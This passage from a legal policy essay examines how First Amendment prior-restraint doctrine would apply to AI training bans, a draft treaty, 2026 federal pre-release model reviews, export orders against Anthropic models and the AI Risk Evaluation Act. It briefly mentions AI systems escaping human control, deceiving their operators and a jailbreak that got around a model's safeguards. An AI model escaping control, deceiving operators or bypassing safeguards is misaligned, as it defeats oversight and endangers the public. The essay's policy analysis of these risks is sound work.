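Much would depend on what the department examined. If the department based a charter on a company's security and finances, its review would resemble the review of general qualifications that Justice O'Connor described in the Dallas case. But if officials could withdraw the charter because of a model's answers, it would be close to the evaluation permit. The department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. Ordering a developer to stop its model from attacking computers raises few speech problems, but an order to stop it from misleading people would require officials to decide what is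 misleading, and the developer should be able to contest that order promptly in court.

People who violated the ban or the pause, or tried to get around them, could face up to 20 years in prison, which Sanders and Casar compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the two call the "corporate death penalty". If that means dissolving a convicted company and taking its property, *Alexander* is a helpful precedent, because the government there took an entire business because of seven items.

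The government would have to wait for the trial, however. In *Fort Wayne Books v. Indiana* (1989), the Court held that officials couldn't seize a bookstore's stock before a court had found that the store had broken the law. A department that closed an AI company on suspicion would risk losing in court for the same reason. A judge's order to secure one suspect model's weights briefly would be easier to defend.

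### Exceptions in a draft treaty

Sanders and Casar also want international agreements against superintelligence. In 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit where Scher works, published a draft of one. It would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders and Casar bill. The agreement's technical body could authorize exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, and for other fields its director-general deems safe.

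The named fields resemble the exemptions in the model ban, although the treaty body would still have to authorize them. If Congress copied those fields into a statute and defined them by function, developers could rely on them without asking permission. The phrase "deems safe" is more troubling because it could give one official, who would not answer to an American court, a power much like the Secretary's waiver.

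A treaty wouldn't solve this problem. The Court held in *Boos v. Barry* (1988) that Congress still had to comply with the First Amendment when it restricted protest signs outside foreign embassies, despite the country's duty to protect them. Congress could still carry out the treaty by treating the director-general's list as a proposal. An American agency would then publish each exempt class as a rule that covers every developer who fits the class.

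### What a drafter gains and loses by choosing a ban

With a ban, the government doesn't need to evaluate a planned model in 14 days or prove its danger to a judge before each run. A compute threshold is also easy to enforce evenly, because an inspector can count chips and hours without reading the model's output. A complete ban requires less procedure too, because nobody is entitled to train above the threshold. Taking away an entitlement can require a fair hearing, so Mark and Scher advise regulators to state clearly what entitlement a developer has to build a model and when it begins.

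In exchange, the government has to justify stopping every run, including the harmless ones. A challenger will point to the checklist permit and ask why locks and incident reports wouldn't have been enough. That objection is strong if the legislature mainly fears theft, but weaker if it fears that a system will escape human control, because no list of security measures reliably prevents that. The legislature should therefore explain in its findings which danger the ban addresses and why a permit could not deal with it.

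A ban also gives the government less information than a permit system, because permit applicants hand over training plans and test results, while someone who intends to break a ban hides them. And punishment comes too late if the harm is irreversible, which was the main argument for requiring permission. A legislature can reduce both problems by requiring owners of large clusters to register and admit inspectors. A judge could then halt an unlawful run before it finished.

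Some supporters of a halt would also restrict AI research, because new methods let developers do more with less compute. Mark and Scher discuss letting agencies classify dangerous findings, as the government does with nuclear secrets. They think this would be a classic prior restraint, which courts almost never allow. Such a rule belongs in a separate law, because if it shared a section with the training ban, a challenger could present the whole section as an attempt to suppress ideas.

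For a legislature that still prefers a ban, the model clause could be rewritten like this:

> (1) No person may begin a covered training run before January 1, 2029.
>
> (2) This section does not apply to a system whose only outputs are numerical weather grids or the coordinates of atoms.
>
> (3) The Agency may exempt another class of system by published rule if no system in that class can complete more than 5 of the 100 tasks in the Schedule 3 intrusion test. The rule must not name a developer and must apply to every system that fits the class.
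>
> (4) No official may waive this section for a particular person.
>
> (5) If a court holds an exemption invalid, the rest of this section remains in force.

Paragraph (4) will be the hardest to keep. Eventually a respected hospital will want to train a model that fits none of the exempt classes, and legislators will want someone to be able to approve it. They can amend the statute or ask the agency for a new class, but either takes months. If that is too slow for them, they would do better to enact a permit with proper safeguards than to restore the Secretary's waiver.

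## Testing two American schemes: the federal model reviews of 2026 and the AI Risk Evaluation Act

No federal law requires a permit to train an AI model. The nearest American examples are a series of federal reviews that began in spring 2026 and a Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Both bear more on release than on training, because they mainly let the government examine a model before the public gets it. But a legislature could easily copy either one into a training law, where some of their gaps would do more damage.

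### How the federal reviews developed

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. It gave some companies access through a program called Project Glasswing and wanted to add more. The White House refused, according to the AI blogger thezvi in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*. Anthropic complied, although it was unclear what law gave the White House the power to refuse.

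On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told officials to develop a classified test of models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Under a voluntary framework, developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which the government would help choose. The law firm King & Spalding noted reports that a May draft had a 90-day review.

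Section 3(c) of the order adds that nothing in that section authorizes a mandatory license for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of AI models. This limits only what officials can do under that section and doesn't affect any powers they have under other laws.

Ten days later the Commerce Department used one of those powers to order Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as described in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, so Anthropic shut the models off for every customer to be sure of complying. Greenberg Traurig, another law firm, knew of no earlier use of export controls like this. The government was apparently concerned about a way to "jailbreak" Fable 5, or get around the safeguards that limit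 its use for tasks such as finding software flaws. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. The government did not publish the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* points out.

Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, according to an Anthropic notice that Willison (2026) reproduced. They had lasted 18 days.

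Before OpenAI launched its next model, GPT-5.6, two White House offices asked the company to limit it to partners the government approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. Quartz (2026) reported that 20 partners would get access, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees the government was approving them "customer by customer". The limited launch came on June 26. The administration cleared a broad launch on July 8, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

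Officials finished the voluntary framework in August but did not publish it. It was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on October 13, when one of Conner's open questions was who had access to it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that big companies had read it while open-source developers were largely left out.

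Since then the administration has relied on promises. On September 29 six companies signed a White House accord of voluntary safety commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026). A new task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, has 120 days to report on AI's risks and the federal government's responsibility, according to Political Wire's *New AI Czar Unveils Goals* (2026). If the 120 days began with that announcement in early October, the report is due around the end of January.

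On December 3 the task force and the six companies agreed on dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By December 31 each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding".

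### When a request counts as a prior restraint

The government would first argue that it imposed no restraint because OpenAI agreed to a request. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963).

Rhode Island had a commission to protect young people from indecent reading. It wrote to book distributors, naming titles it considered objectionable for readers under 18, thanking them in advance for their cooperation, and reminding them that it could recommend prosecutions for obscenity. It also sent its lists to the police, though it had no power itself to ban a book or punish anyone. One distributor received at least 35 of these notices, and a police officer usually came by afterwards to ask what he had done in response. He stopped filling orders for the listed books and took back unsold copies from shops.

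Four publishers sued, and the Court ruled for them by eight votes to one. Justice Brennan, who would write *Freedman* two years later, focused on how the scheme worked in practice. The distributor was legally free to ignore the notices, but Brennan reasoned that people don't lightly ignore an official who hints at prosecution. He concluded that the scheme was a prior restraint, and a worse one than many formal systems, because no court supervised it and nobody got a hearing before the commission listed a book. Officials could still advise a distributor informally about how to comply with a valid law.

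*National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) applied the same principle to a financial regulator. The NRA alleged that Maria Vullo, who supervised insurers in New York, had offered the insurance market Lloyd's leniency on unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. A unanimous Court held that, if this was true, she had violated the First Amendment. Officials may criticize speakers and try to persuade others to shun them, but they may not coerce others into doing so. Judges distinguish persuasion from coercion by looking at the official's tone, her power over the company, whether the company took her words as a threat, and whether she mentioned consequences.

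The NRA never collected damages from Vullo. In 2025 an appeals court held that she could not be held personally liable because the law had not been clear enough when she acted. A developer that asked only for a court order to stop the pressure wouldn't face that problem.

But it would have to prove that the pressure mattered. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, decided a month after *Vullo*, the Court turned away two states and several social media users who blamed federal officials for the removal of posts. They had not shown that the officials were responsible, rather than the companies' own policies.

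For GPT-5.6, that part would be easy to prove, because Altman wrote publicly that OpenAI had planned an open launch and was making a limited one "at the request of the US government". Coercion is harder to prove. The two White House offices don't license AI models, and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's situation. But the request came two weeks after Commerce had forced a competitor's best models offline. The Center for American Progress reads that action as an implicit threat to every later model, and OpenAI may well have heard it that way, whatever the officials intended. Without a witness or a document linking that action to the request, though, a judge could reasonably conclude that OpenAI cooperated because it shared the government's concern about hackers.

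A willing plaintiff may also be hard to find. In *Bantam Books* and *Vullo*, the intermediary gave in, and the speaker it had dropped went to court. Here the company that gave in has the best claim, but it will want the government's goodwill for its next model. A user who wanted to write with GPT-5.6 could sue, but would have to rely on the unsettled argument that listeners and users have rights in a model's output.

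The June 12 directive doesn't need this analysis because it was an agency order. A challenger would start from *Bernstein* and the other encryption cases.

### Applying the questions to the federal reviews

If a court found that the reviews were compulsory in practice, their nexus to expression would be strong, and stronger than that of most training permits. Keeping a finished model from the public is a lot like keeping a newspaper from its readers. Developers come back with every new model, and the officials deal only with AI. The officials also have great power to favor one company or customer over another. The Center for American Progress gives the example of officials naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic one. It doesn't claim that this happened, but under *Lakewood* a challenger to a permit law doesn't have to show that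 it did.

The government has a decent argument that its reviews are content-neutral, because the benchmark measures hacking ability, not opinions. The argument would be stronger if outsiders could confirm that officials consider nothing else. A judge might not take the administration's neutrality on trust, because it has also issued an order against "woke AI", though that order concerns models the government buys.

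The standards are the worst part. *Lakewood* requires limits that bind the official, and a secret framework can't easily provide them, even if the classified threshold is precise and though the order lets officials share assessments with developers "as appropriate". There was also no settled practice to rely on. By July, a refusal to widen access to Mythos, a shutdown of two models and a staggered launch had each come about by a different route.

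The 30 days in the order limit how early the government gets access before a developer's planned release to partners. They aren't a deadline in *Freedman*'s sense, because the order doesn't require a decision by day 30 and sets no limit on the next stage, when only trusted partners have the model. GPT-5.6 spent 12 days in that stage, which would fit within the 14 days that the Supreme Court gave customs agents in 1971. But the agents then had to go to court or release the goods, while nothing obliged the White House to do either.

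No one has assigned a burden of proof. If Anthropic's account is right, the government shut down two commercial products without giving the company its evidence in writing, which would make the shutdown hard even to contest.

The order includes the routine disclaimer that it creates no rights enforceable against the government, but that can't take away a constitutional claim. Export controls are harder to challenge. If the June directive rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual statute for reviewing agency decisions, wouldn't apply, though a court could still hear a First Amendment claim. Eighteen days is also very little time to bring a case, get classified evidence before a judge and win.

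### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's dispute with the Department of Defense is an unusually direct example of the risk of retaliation that worried the Court in *Lakewood*.

The department wanted AI companies to accept "all lawful use" of their models in military contracts. Anthropic wouldn't give up its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the department designated the company a "supply chain risk", a label meant to keep untrustworthy suppliers out of government systems, and Anthropic sued.

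In March Judge Rita Lin, a federal trial judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the government's measures because she thought Anthropic would probably prove that the government was punishing it for its public position. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend a separate designation, made under a different statute, while it considered the company's challenge. By June Anthropic had asked the San Francisco court for judgment without a trial. Noble and McSherry (2026), in *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory*, describe a brief that their organization, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, filed in support. They call the administration's approach to AI safety haphazard at best and unconstitutional at worst. In August the administration was still defending the designation in court.

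The June export directive was not necessarily retaliation. It came from a different department, it cited a specific security problem, and Commerce withdrew it within three weeks. The government also limited OpenAI's model, even though OpenAI had signed its own Pentagon contract. But it sent OpenAI a request before launch, while its order to Anthropic took working products away from customers. Perhaps that was only because Anthropic's models were already out.

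An outsider can't tell, and a company that claimed retaliation would have to prove the motive in court.

### Whether early review was justified anyway

Some people who dislike how the reviews work still think the government was right to start them. If a new model can find flaws in much of the world's software, the people who maintain that software need time to fix it before attackers get the same model. thezvi supports a review system for the largest models if it has formal procedures that are hard to abuse, and blames the improvised system on years of refusing to prepare anything better. He expected insiders to use the improvised system as a weapon. He quotes Neil Chilson, a technology policy analyst, who argues that informal, arbitrary decisions can be worse than formal regulation because they favor the well connected.

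People disagree less than one might expect about whether government should have some such power. The Center for American Progress, which calls the reviews licensing in all but name, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model, with mandatory disclosure, access to courts and perhaps a congressional override. In a statement quoted by EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it would accept a power to block unsafe deployments under a "transparent, fair, clear" statutory process. OpenAI cooperated but objected to this kind of access process becoming "the long-term default", according to Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6*.

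The case for urgency is convincing for April, and perhaps for June, because a government that has just learned of a serious danger can't spend a year writing rules before it acts. The case is much less convincing for October, when the rules existed and officials were still keeping them secret. Officials have good reasons to hide the questions in a hacking test, but it's hard to think of a good reason to hide how long the review takes, who makes the decision and how a company can contest it.

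If the reviews were extended to training, they would be much harder to defend. The order already lets developers ask whether a model "under development" is covered, so officials may see some models early. But before training, officials would have to judge the developer's earlier models, as under the evaluation permit, using a threshold nobody else can see. The government would also have less need for speed, since a training run takes weeks or months and it could go to court in the meantime.

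The December commitments would adapt better. Congress could require an outside auditor and a written set of controls before a large training run, and an official could check for both without reading any of the model's output. That would be a checklist permit, provided the law specified what the auditor must examine.

### What the AI Risk Evaluation Act requires

Senator Josh Hawley introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, on September 29, 2025. It went to the Commerce Committee and, like the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. It is milder than that bill, and its text is public, so a drafter could fix most of its problems.

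The bill covers AI systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in the model clauses. The Department of Energy would set up a program to test them for dangers such as escaping human control or deceiving their operators. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over "materials and information necessary to carry out the program", which could include the model's code, training data and weights. Nobody could deploy a covered system without meeting these duties, and "deploy" includes publishing an open-source model. The fine for a violation would be at least $1 million a day.

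The bill sets no pass mark. The department would test a system and give the developer a formal report on its risks, with recommended precautions, but a bad report wouldn't stop the release, and no one would issue a permit. On paper, a developer that has taken part and handed over what the department asked for may release any system.

The government would call the Act a disclosure law with a penalty rather than a license to speak, and could cite *Freedman* and *Riley*, which both let a state demand material from speakers. A challenger would answer that the department controls when a developer has complied, because the Act doesn't define "participate." The department can hold up a release by testing slowly if participating means finishing the tests, or by continuing to send requests if it means answering them.

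The penalty makes a cautious developer likely to wait for the department's approval even though the bill doesn't require it, much as political speakers asked the Federal Election Commission for advice in *Citizens United*. In practice, the bill could work as a permit system for any developer that can't risk the penalty. A court might or might not see it that way, but the risk is large enough to plan for.

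### Applying the questions to the bill

The bill does fairly well on content. Testers would read a lot of model output, and some of what they look for, such as deception, depends on words. But the results don't decide whether a developer may release the model, so officials have less power to punish an answer they dislike. Officials could gain more power informally. If the department recommended precautions and then kept asking for more documents until the developer adopted them, the developer could cite *Bantam Books*.

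The bill's standards are weak in one place, the limit on what materials can be requested. The bill lists what a request "may include", but the only limit is that the materials be "necessary to carry out the program". The program's purposes include advising Congress on superintelligence and possible nationalization, so almost any document could be necessary for one of them. A demand for training data is also more sensitive than a demand for security records, particularly if courts accept Barthold's view that choosing the data is editorial work.

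Another problem is that compliance attaches to the developer, not the system. A company arguing with the department about documents for one model apparently can't release a different one either. Since deploying includes providing access, the company might even have to withdraw models that people already use.

The bill sets no deadline for finishing a test or for confirming that a developer has handed over enough. Its only deadlines would give the department 90 days to set up the program and 360 days to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which must recommend licensing requirements among other things. The program would end after seven years.

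Read literally, the Act would require developers to take part in a program for up to 90 days before it exists, because the duty to participate has no separate starting date. The duty also has no end date, although the program does. A judge would probably interpret the duty sensibly in both cases, but a developer facing a $90 million fine for the first 90 days might not want to rely on that.

The bill doesn't specify who bears the burden of proof, whether the fine is civil or criminal, or who imposes it. If the government had to sue to collect, it would ordinarily have to prove the violation. That would be an advantage for the developer over a permit system, where it has to wait for permission. But the daily fine puts the risk on the developer during the lawsuit. A developer that releases its model and loses in court a year later would owe at least $365 million. For an open-source model, the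 total might never stop growing, since nobody can recall published weights.

The fine would also deter some developers more than others. The idle 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier example would cost $4.8 million a day, so a large company might rationally release its model and pay the fine, which a university couldn't afford to do.

The bill contains no right of appeal. A developer could probably sue under the general statute for challenging agency action, but that works best against a final decision, and a department that keeps asking for more information hasn't made one.

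A short replacement would fix most of this:

> (1) A developer complies with this section for a system once the developer has delivered its Schedule 1 items.
>
> (2) The Secretary may list missing items only once, within 3 days of delivery.
>
> (3) The developer may deploy the system 28 days after delivery, whatever the test results, unless a court orders otherwise.
>
> (4) A developer may ask the District Court at any time to decide whether it has complied. No fine accrues while the case is pending, unless the developer brought it in bad faith.
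>
> (5) This section applies only while the program is accepting systems for testing.

Chicago's park officials could make applicants wait at most 28 days for a first decision. That limit is defensible here only because nobody refuses a release over what a model wrote. If Congress later adds a passing score for models' answers, the department should have to go to court within 14 days and prove its case. This is a good place to follow Vagle's advice and write the protections into the law before anyone knows whether courts will require them.

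The bill counts as a developer anyone who takes steps to start a training run, so the department could apparently demand plans and data before the run begins and fine a developer that refused, but it couldn't forbid the run. If Congress replaced "deploy" with "begin training", an unanswered request for documents would be enough to keep a model from ever being trained, with no deadline and no appeal. If the amendment also limited those requests to a closed list of security documents, the result would be very close to the checklist permit.

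### Results

| Question | Federal reviews of 2026 | AI Risk Evaluation Act |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a nexus to expression? | Strong, if a court finds the reviews compulsory. A challenger to the GPT-5.6 limits must first prove coercion | Arguable. Nobody issues a permit, but the department can delay compliance |
| Is it content-based? | Probably not, if officials consider only hacking ability. Secrecy makes that hard to check | Probably not, because test results don't decide whether a developer may release a model |
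| Are there binding standards? | No public ones. The threshold is classified, and the framework was still secret in October | Partly. The compute threshold is clear, but "participate" and "necessary" are open-ended |
| Is there a deadline? | No. The 30 days limit early access and don't force a decision | No deadline for tests or for confirming compliance |
| Who bears the burden of proof? | Nobody has assigned it | The bill is silent. The government would probably have to prove a violation, while fines build up |
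| Is there prompt court review? | None provided. Constitutional claims remain possible but slow | None provided. General law may allow a suit |
| What if it reached training? | Officials would have to judge earlier models by a secret standard, as in an evaluation permit without safeguards | A dispute over documents could block a run. A closed list would make it a checklist permit |
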